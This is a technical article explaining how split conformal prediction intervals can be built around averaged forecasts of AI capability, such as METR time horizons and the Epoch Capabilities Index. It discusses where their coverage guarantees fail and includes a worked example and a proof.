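# Conformal prediction intervals for combined forecasts of AI capability: what their coverage guarantees mean and where they fail

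## Prediction intervals and combined forecasts: the basic ideas

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for adding a range to a forecast. It sets the width of the range from the errors of earlier forecasts, and if those errors are representative of the next one, it guarantees how often the range will contain the result. The method is hard to apply to AI forecasts because there are few past cases and each new generation of AI systems may behave differently from the one before.

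Someone who averages several forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do at the end of next year gets a single number. They also want to know how wide a range around that number should be to contain the actual result nine times in ten.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), three groups forecast the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that any AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. With equal weights, the average is 3.3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, the testing organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its results, at 3 hours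 6 minutes. The figure had almost reached the average forecast with more than seven months of the year left, and readers can't tell from the average alone whether 4 hours by December would be a surprise, or 10. The half-hour spread between the groups can't serve as a range for the outcome, because it measures only how far the groups disagree, and groups that agree can all be wrong.

In symbols, if $M$ forecasters predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and receive weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$, the combined forecast is

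$$\hat{y} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m f_m ,$$

with every weight equal to 1/3 in the survey example.

Forecasts of AI draw on benchmark scores, trend models and expert estimates. A benchmark score is an AI system's result on a fixed set of tasks, such as the hard programming problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. A trend model is a curve fitted to past data and extended forward. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), for instance, takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially, so a speed-up of 2 becomes 3 after one doubling and 5 after the next. An expert estimate is a person's own prediction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the experts' median forecast for 2026 on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems was 14%, which AI systems exceeded soon after the survey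 closed. An average of many forecasts can be more accurate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth.

### Intervals, coverage and quantiles

A point forecast is a single number, like the 3.3 hours above. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future observation with a stated probability. The interval's width can matter more than its centre. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (Qu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a house valued at 1 million. A 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.1 million means something very different to a lender or a seller than one from 0.5 to 1.5 million.

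People often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals. A confidence interval usually concerns a fixed but unknown quantity, whereas a prediction interval concerns a value that has yet to occur (Chatfield, 1998, *Prediction Intervals*). Suppose an AI system sits the same test 100 times, and its scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10. A 90% confidence interval for its true average runs from about 48.4 to 51.6, while a 90% prediction interval for its 101st score runs from about 33.5 to 66.5. With 10,000 sittings, the confidence interval narrows to about a third of a point wide but the prediction interval hardly changes, because more data make the estimate of the average more precise without reducing the spread of individual scores.

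Coverage is the probability that an interval contains its target. Nominal coverage is the stated probability, and actual coverage is the true one. If intervals labelled 90% contain the target only 82% of the time in the long run, the coverage gap is 8 percentage points. A short record gives little information about actual coverage. Intervals with 90% actual coverage will contain 16 or fewer of 20 targets about 13% of the time, so a forecaster with 16 hits out of 20 may have a sound method and have been unlucky.

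A quantile is a cut-off that a given share of a set of numbers does not exceed. For example, ten past forecasts of a benchmark score might have missed, in either direction, by 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 points. Five of these errors are no larger than 4, so 4 is the 0.5 quantile, and nine are no larger than 9, so 9 is the 0.9 quantile. A band of 9 points either side of each forecast would have contained nine of the ten results.

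Most forecasters have not set interval widths this way. According to Chatfield, the common formula multiplies the estimated standard deviation of the error by a number from the bell curve (1.645 for a 90% interval) and assumes that the analyst has found the right statistical model. In practice, he reports, more than 5% of outcomes typically fall outside 95% intervals. Possible reasons are that the errors have heavier tails than the bell curve, the analyst picked the wrong model, or the world changed after the model was fitted.

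Chatfield describes an exercise in which the statistician David Draper assessed ten econometric models for predicting the price of oil from data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Only about a fifth of the total predictive variance (the square of the standard deviation) came from uncertainty about the future once a single model had been chosen, but analysts normally count only that part. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so an interval based on that fifth alone would be less than half as wide as it should be.

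Combining forecasts makes the point forecast more accurate on average, but Chatfield knew of no simple formula for the prediction interval around a combined forecast. He could suggest only resampling or a Bayesian treatment, in which the analyst assigns a probability to each candidate model.

### A short history of conformal prediction

Forecasters were using past errors to set the width of intervals before the coverage guarantee existed. Chatfield describes how Williams and Goodman, in 1971, fitted a forecasting method to the early part of a series of telephone-line counts, forecast the later part, and set their limits from the errors. This took a lot of computing for its time, and few people followed them. The guarantee came from machine learning. In 1998, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's *Learning by Transduction* attached a degree of confidence to each answer of a program that told handwritten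 2s from 7s. It tried both labels on the new digit and checked how unusual each looked beside 800 labelled examples. Methods of this kind had to restart their computations for every new case. In 2002, *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, by Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, removed most of that computation with the split version, which fits the forecast on one part of the past data and measures its errors on the rest, the calibration set. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, by Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2018), developed a general framework for regression (predicting a number from other numbers) that works with essentially any fitting procedure. Qu and colleagues extended this approach to averaged forecasts in 2025. They allow every statistical model in the average to be wrong, and they knew of no earlier published procedure that gave valid intervals for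 non-Bayesian averages, even with fixed weights.

### Exchangeability and stationarity

All of this rests on past errors being able to stand in for the next one. The usual way to make that precise is exchangeability. Observations $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every reordering $\sigma$, where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same probability distribution as". In words, shuffling the observations changes nothing about how probable they are.

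Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product and the order of the factors does not change it. For example, rolling a 2 and then a 5 with a fair die has probability 1/6 × 1/6, and so does rolling a 5 and then a 2.

Exchangeable observations can still be dependent, as long as reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) give an example with two binary variables, in which (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8 and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8. Swapping the two variables doesn't change these probabilities, so the pair is exchangeable. But the variables are dependent, because when the first is 0, the probability that the second is 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

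If ten past errors and the next one are exchangeable, and no two are equal, the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 10 in 11 chance (about 91%) of being no larger than the largest past error, but only a 9 in 11 chance (about 82%) of being no larger than the ninth smallest. The band of 9 points from the earlier example would fall short of 90% coverage, so the conformal procedure makes a small correction when it picks the width.

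Now suppose the same ten errors had arrived in increasing order, from 0.5 to 14. The quantiles would be the same, but because the errors are growing, a reasonable forecaster would give the next one less than a 91% chance of staying under 14.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their method on Boston house values, whose order hardly matters. They split 506 houses into fitting, calibration and test sets in 100 different ways. With one version of their forecaster, intervals labelled 90%, 95% and 99% contained 93.6%, 97.4% and 99.3% of the values. The largest shortfall in any version was 0.2 percentage points, when intervals labelled 99% contained 98.8% of the values. By the rank argument, the 90% intervals should have contained almost exactly 90%, so something in the experiment made them too wide. The results are decent evidence that the method works on data that can be shuffled, but AI systems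 come in only one order.

For series that unfold in time, statisticians usually ask for stationarity instead. A series is stationary if

$$(Z_{t_1}, \dots, Z_{t_k}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{t_1+h}, \dots, Z_{t_k+h})$$

for every choice of times $t_1, \dots, t_k$ and every shift $h$. Any stretch of the series then has the same joint distribution as the same stretch moved earlier or later. Order may matter; the date may not.

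A series with a trend is neither exchangeable nor stationary. Suppose a benchmark score in year $t$ is either $10t - 1$ or $10t + 1$, with equal probability. The first two scores can be 9 and then 19 but never 19 and then 9, so they are not exchangeable. The first score is always near 10 and the second always near 20, so the series is not stationary either. Series without a visible slope can also lack these properties. According to a page from Utrecht University, examples include series whose variance changes over time, and random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a new random step.

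Conformal prediction can still work when the scores have a trend, because it uses the forecast's errors rather than the scores themselves. TU Delft's *Time Series Stationarity* applies the definition to what remains after the trend is removed. In the example above, removing the trend leaves independent errors of plus or minus 1, which are exchangeable, like die rolls. This holds only if the forecaster has the trend right and the trend continues.

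A stationary series can still be strongly dependent. Chatfield's standard example is the first-order autoregressive model,

$$X_t = \varphi X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

in which each value is a fraction $\varphi$ of the last plus an independent shock. It is stationary when $\varphi$ lies between −1 and 1 and the series has been running long enough to forget where it started. With $\varphi = 0.9$, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 and values ten steps apart a correlation of about 0.35. Exchangeable observations would show the same correlation at any distance, so this series is stationary and not exchangeable. If the $X_t$ are forecast errors with a bell-curve distribution, a fixed band can contain 90% of them over the long run and still miss in clusters: after an error of two standard deviations, which lies outside the band, the next error falls outside it too with a probability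 of about 64%.

Some textbooks use a weaker kind of stationarity, which requires only that means, variances and covariances stay constant. Qu and colleagues point out that this is not enough for prediction intervals. For example, a series of independent errors could start with errors of +1 or −1, each with probability 1/2, and later switch to errors of 0 with probability 3/4 and +2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. The early and later errors both have mean 0 and variance 1, but a band from −1 to +1 contains every early error and only 75% of the later ones.

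The coverage guarantee is stronger under exchangeability than under stationarity. Under exchangeability, Qu and colleagues prove that coverage is at least the nominal level for any number of past cases. For a stationary series, they prove only that coverage approaches the nominal level as cases accumulate, and they need further conditions, including that one long run of the series be representative of the whole process. In their simulations, coverage was already close to the nominal level with 100 observations and closer with 200, but AI forecasters seldom have nearly that many.

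### What "distribution-free" means

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever shape the distribution of the data has. The errors can be lopsided or heavy-tailed, and the forecast can come from a bad statistical model or a hunch. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the guarantee also holds for small samples, where the usual large-sample approximations do not.

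Distribution-free coverage guarantees still require the data to be exchangeable. This is an assumption about the data's joint distribution, and it is hard to satisfy for anything that changes over time.

The coverage guarantee also doesn't ensure that the interval is useful. Lei and colleagues note that the interval's length depends on the quality of the underlying forecast. A forecaster who answered zero to every question would still get a valid 90% interval, but it would be too wide to act on. With too few past cases, the interval becomes infinite.

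The guarantee is also an average over all cases, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call marginal coverage. Lei and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee for each kind of case separately, which no method can provide with intervals of finite length unless it makes further assumptions. Suppose AI progress is ordinary in 80% of years and jumps in the other 20%. An interval that contains the result in 97.5% of ordinary years and 60% of jump years has the stated overall coverage of 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. But in jump years, when people most need the interval, it misses the result 40% of the time.

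## What the evaluators measure and what the interval must contain

In AI forecasting the word "average" covers two different operations. The first is averaging several forecasts of the same number. In the survey example, three groups forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, and once METR has published that number, anyone can see how far off the average forecast was. The second is averaging scores on different benchmarks. In the data of the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 system (at its "high" setting) scores 84% on a mock maths competition and 10% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. The two scores measure different things, so their average, 47%, is a new quantity rather than an estimate of a number that will be revealed later.

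Changing the weights in a combined forecast changes the prediction but not the outcome, while changing them in a benchmark average changes the outcome itself. OpenAI's o4-mini scores 82% on the mock competition and 17% on the other test, so with equal weights it beats o3 by 49.5 to 47. With 90% of the weight on the mock competition, o3 wins by 76.6 to 75.5, and no later observation can show which weighting was right.

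Forecasters often do both, averaging several people's predictions of a score that is itself an average across benchmarks. They have to fix the benchmark weights before they can interpret past errors, because the weights determine what was being forecast.

### The interval covers the next reported score

Conformal prediction works from past errors, and a forecast has an error only once someone has observed the outcome. For AI capability, the observed outcome is a score that an evaluator reports. Write $\theta$ for an AI system's true ability, $u$ for the measurement error and $y = \theta + u$ for the reported score. The error of a forecast $\hat{y}$ is then

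$$y - \hat{y} = (\theta - \hat{y}) + u .$$

Forecasters can observe only the left-hand side in past cases. Suppose the forecaster's error about true ability has a standard deviation of 3 points, the measurement error has one of 4, and the two are independent and follow bell curves. The observed errors then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, which gives a 90% interval of about 8.2 points either side of the forecast. An interval for true ability would need only 4.9 points either side. But the forecaster can't work that out from past errors, because standard deviations of 4 for the forecasting error and 3 for the measurement error would produce the same total.

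In this example, the wider interval would still contain true ability at least 90% of the time, but that stops being true when the measurement error has a constant part. If leaked answers raise every score by 10 points, a forecaster who learns from past scores will also forecast 10 points too high, so the observed errors look no worse than before. The interval still contains the reported score 90% of the time, but it contains the true ability only a little more than a quarter of the time.

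The target has to be a number that someone will publish, and a forecast question should name the evaluator, the benchmark version, the success rate and the date.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR estimates its time horizon with a statistical model rather than measuring it directly. METR (2026) describes the procedure in a March research note, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reviews it before proposing changes.

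METR's suite contained 228 tasks, mostly software engineering, in 79 families of similar tasks. Skilled people first attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours). For the 29% of tasks that had no usable time, METR used an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

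For each AI system, METR fits a curve to the passes and fails:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} ,$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task and $p(t)$ the probability of success. At $t = h$ the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable, and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 similar tasks count as much as 4 unrelated ones.

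The horizon at any other success rate follows by solving for $t$:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad h_{0.8} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} .$$

If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours with a slope of 1 and 45 minutes with a slope of 0.5. The 80% horizon, which the survey asked about, is therefore very sensitive to the slope.

METR computes a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and the AI system had nearly exhausted them. METR's David Rein publicly warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy", according to Understanding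 AI.

This interval covers the noise in measuring one existing system, and a prediction interval for the next system has to leave room for the same noise. In January, Cotra's middle 60% range for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 ran from 15 to 40 hours, a factor of 2.7. If the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its middle 60% would span a factor of about 3. The noise in measuring one system was about as large as Cotra's uncertainty about a year of progress. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because part of the noise comes from METR's choice of tasks. All AI systems face the same tasks, so some of that error is shared by every figure on the chart and doesn't affect forecasts of the next one.

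### How far the horizon moves with the method

The March note fits other reasonable curves to the same results. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 across these curves, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

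METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Anyone who forecast the published figure before the correction could have missed by that much even if they were right about AI. The note concludes that the results of reasonable choices mostly stay inside the confidence intervals, but this is only slightly reassuring because the intervals are so wide.

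Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption, that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replace the line with a flexible rising function $f$, the same for all AI systems:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t) .$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI system $j$. When fitted to the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

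To test this, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves on the rest and predicted the held-out results. The flexible curve and a more elaborate version that also gives each task its own difficulty both beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. This is good evidence that the straight line is wrong for this suite, but a different collection of tasks might have its flat stretch somewhere else or not have one.

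Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores $\alpha_j$, once rescaled, almost coincide with METR's horizons, so METR's chart may be a good record of ability in units that aren't quite human minutes. Where $f$ is flat, a small error in ability becomes a large error in minutes, so errors from the years of 4-minute horizons may be a poor guide to how wide the interval should be at 10 hours. A forecaster could calibrate on the ability scores and then convert the ends of the interval into hours, which leaves coverage unchanged because $f$ is always increasing. This works up to about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks, beyond which the shape of $f$ is unknown.

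The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

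If an error multiplies horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours by 2.3, they become 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, which still double at each step. Forecasts of the growth rate therefore remain valid, and so do intervals in percentage terms, as long as the same error affects the past figures and the next one. If METR corrected the error just before publishing the next figure, the interval would probably miss that figure. ErnestScribbler also names a bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the error would grow with task length and the doubling time could change as well.

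Doubling times vary much more when the definition of the horizon changes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI system is more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Much of the difference follows from the slopes of the AI and human curves. If the AI system's curve has slope $\beta_a$ and the human curve a shallower slope $\beta_h$, and neither slope changes, the logarithm of the crossing point grows $\beta_a/(\beta_a - \beta_h)$ times as fast as that of the 50% horizon. With a human slope half as steep, it grows twice as fast. Estimates of the 80% horizon also differ. METR's alternative curves raise it by up to a factor of 2, while *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which models the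 difficulty of individual tasks, puts it about ten times lower.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The time horizon depends on one suite of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, most of which any given AI system has never taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They model the score of AI system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

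$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big) ,$$

where $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One unit more gives 73% on a benchmark with slope 1, and 88% on one with slope 2.

AI systems tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose all slopes are 1 and one system scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Its capability must be 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. A system that scores 50% on the hard benchmark is then 3 units more capable than one that scores 50% on the easy benchmark, even if the two systems were never tested on the same benchmark.

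Ho and colleagues left out AI systems with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using least squares with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Their data contained 1,324 scores for 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and the formula in effect fills in the rest.

The formula doesn't fix the units. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (high) has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, with GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 (high) at about 150. Each new batch of results also changes the fit, and with it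 the index scores of old AI systems, which makes it harder to keep a record of forecast errors. Forecasters who give an interval for the index therefore have to state which fit it refers to.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture what an AI system can do. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4.1 mini and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 134.7 and 133.6 on the index, but 45% and 9% on the mock maths competition. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude systems did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, as did Gemini systems on one involving images. The interval for a system's index score can therefore be narrow even when the interval for its score on a particular test is very wide.

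The index can also predict time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the index to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the AI systems that had both figures. On the rest, the line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm. The predicted horizon is $\exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$, where $C_m$ is the system's index value, and the exponential magnifies small errors in $C_m$. The ten most capable systems in their data lay within about 0.2 units of each other, a difference that changes the predicted horizon by a factor of 2.1.

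### Benchmark tasks and laboratories' own work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic marking, and the AI system works alone. Research inside an AI company is messier. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, its agents succeeded on 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. These reports can both be true, since a system that sometimes completes a three-day task may still fail more than half of the three-hour ones. But estimating a time horizon requires a success rate, which only the November report gives.

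If success falls as tasks get longer, a 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours on this work. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is four to six times as long.

The comparison is crude. It compares an Anthropic system from early in the year with OpenAI's agents in November. Researchers also choose what to delegate, which could raise the success rate if they hand over tasks that suit an agent, or lower it if they hand over tasks that nobody could have completed. Fortune (2026) reports from OpenAI's September figures that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those are hours of agent time, so they can't be placed on METR's axis, but they suggest that agents working alone would have done worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its AI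 systems, reports that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that humans remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much larger gaps at 80% success. Naam's benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times Google's when the same AI systems are compared. For the best system available on 1 September, the benchmark-based horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing different AI systems accounts for about three-quarters of the size of these larger ratios. The benchmark-based horizons are also converted from the Epoch index rather than measured by METR, and METR's data are least settled at the 80% success rate. The gap is probably real, but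 its size is very uncertain.

A workplace horizon may not even be well defined. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes humans poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When the success curve is nearly flat, small changes in the data can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%. Even if the horizon is well defined, an interval calibrated on METR's figures covers METR's next figure. To build an interval for workplace performance, a forecaster would need a series of past workplace results and matching forecasts, and companies have only just begun to publish such results.

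### When evaluators share their errors

Averaging many evaluators should cancel some of their errors. How much it cancels depends on how far the errors move together. Suppose each of $M$ evaluators has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error adds up $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$, and divides by $M^2$:

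$$\frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right) .$$

Adding evaluators shrinks only the second term. With $\rho = 0.6$ and $M = 10$, the bracket is $0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64$, so the standard deviation is $0.8\sigma$. Ten independent evaluators would reduce it to $0.32\sigma$. The ten correlated ones reduce the variance only as much as about 1.6 independent ones would.

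| Number of evaluators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 3 | 0.58σ | 0.73σ | 0.86σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.61σ | 0.80σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.55σ | 0.78σ |

The same formula applies to forecasters. The value 0.6 is only an illustration, but there are reasons to expect AI benchmarks to be highly correlated. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared horizons on tasks as varied as science questions, self-driving and computer use, and found a similar trend across them, though each was noisy. A writer at Transformer objects that this agreement shows little, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train hard for all of these benchmarks.

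Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent either. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if they were, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all fails under the straight-line curve. The actual share is 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks.

Conformal prediction has an advantage here because it doesn't require knowing $\rho$. The forecaster records the past errors of the average itself. These include any error the components shared, but only if it appeared in the past cases as a difference between the forecast and the reported score.

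Suppose the target is the average score on ten benchmarks. Forecast errors on each have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.6, since an unexpectedly good AI system tends to do well on all of them. Errors in the average then have a standard deviation of 4 points. If they follow a bell curve and there are plenty of past cases, the 90% interval extends about 6.6 points either side of the forecast. Now suppose the next AI system has trained on leaked answers to all ten benchmarks, which raises every score, and therefore the average, by 8 points. The calibration set contains no such leak, so the interval stays the same width, and the probability that it contains the reported average falls from 90% to about 36%.

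## How a split conformal interval is built round an averaged forecast

A split conformal interval is a combined forecast plus and minus one of the errors that the same forecasting rule made in the past. Qu and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Divide the past cases into a fitting set and a calibration set of about equal size. If the order of the cases carries no information, divide them at random. If they form a time series, fit on the earlier half and calibrate on the later half.
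2. Using only the fitting set, fit every forecaster and choose the weights. The result is a fixed rule, $\hat\mu$, which turns the known facts about a case, $x$, into a combined forecast.
3. Apply the rule to each of the $m$ calibration cases and record the absolute error, $R_i = |y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)|$.
4. Sort the errors and take the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean "round up". Call this error $d$.
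5. Forecast the new case with the same rule. The interval runs from $d$ below the forecast to $d$ above it.

The fitting and calibration sets don't have to be the same size. Lei and colleagues suggest that a larger fitting set may help when the fitting is complex, because more data can reduce the forecast's errors. Experts' predictions and published trend forecasts need no fitting, so if the weights are also fixed in advance, every past case can go into the calibration set, provided that the forecasts were made before the outcomes. Records for AI are short, which makes this a strong reason to keep the weights simple.

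### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a group has made 19 combined forecasts of the time horizons of new AI systems. All the numbers in this example are invented. The group measures its errors in doublings, so forecasting 4 hours when the result is 8 is an error of 1, and so is forecasting 8 when the result is 4. In order of size, the errors are

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5.

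For the next AI system, three forecasters predict 16, 32 and 64 hours, or $2^4$, $2^5$ and $2^6$. With equal weights, the average on the log scale is 5, which corresponds to 32 hours. (Averaging the hours themselves would give 37.3.) For a 90% interval, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, and the 18th smallest error is 1.2. The interval runs from $2^{3.8}$ to $2^{6.2}$, or about 14 to 74 hours. It extends 42 hours above the forecast and 18 below, but each end differs from the forecast by a factor of 2.3.

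The interval's width doesn't depend on how much the three forecasters disagree. If all three had said 32 hours, the interval would have been the same. Qu and colleagues also offer a version whose width varies with the circumstances of each forecast.

Absolute errors also don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a variant that treats overestimates and underestimates separately and allows a 5% chance of a miss on each side. If all 19 forecasts had been too low, the limits would be 0.1 and 1.5 doublings above the new forecast of 32 hours, giving an interval from 34 to 91 hours. The forecast would fall outside its own interval, which is reasonable because the group would never have forecast too high. The interval would also be narrower on the log scale, at 1.4 doublings instead of 2.4.

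### Proof of the coverage guarantee

If $R_{m+1}$ is the error on the next case and $R_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration error, the interval contains the target exactly when $R_{m+1} \le R_{(k)}$.

Assume for now that no two errors are equal. If the next error is below $R_{(k)}$, at most $k-1$ calibration errors are smaller than it, so its rank among all $m+1$ errors is at most $k$. If it is above $R_{(k)}$, at least $k$ calibration errors are smaller, so its rank is at least $k+1$. The interval therefore contains the target exactly when the next error's rank is between 1 and $k$. When the errors are exchangeable, all $m+1$ ranks are equally likely, and

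$$P(\text{the interval contains the target}) = \frac{k}{m+1} .$$

Because $k$ is $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, it is at least that number and less than one above it. Dividing by $m+1$ gives both bounds:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the interval contains the target}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{m+1} .$$

With 19 cases, a 90% interval has coverage of 18/20, exactly 90%. With 20 cases, $k$ is 19 and the coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%.

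Tied errors can push coverage above the upper bound but not below the lower one. For example, if a forecaster always misses by exactly 1 point, the interval contains the target every time. The lower bound still holds because the ranks remain equally likely if the forecaster breaks ties at random, and a next error equal to $R_{(k)}$ is inside the interval however the tie is broken. The lower bound comes from the inventors of conformal prediction, and Lei and colleagues proved the upper one.

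### Why wrong statistical models do no harm

The proof does not require the forecasts to be good. If the statistical models in the average leave out something important, the calibration errors are large and the interval is wide. But the next error comes from the same flawed rule, so its rank is still equally likely to be anything from 1 to $m+1$. The proof also holds for any number of models, even if some are special cases of others.

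The weights can also be estimated from data without affecting the coverage guarantee, as long as the data come from the fitting set, because the weights are then fixed before the forecaster uses the calibration cases. Formally, Angelopoulos and colleagues require the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable given the fitting set. Qu and colleagues point out that this covers Bayesian averages too. A conformal interval round a Bayesian average keeps its coverage guarantee even if the statistical models are wrong, which is generally not true of the usual Bayesian interval.

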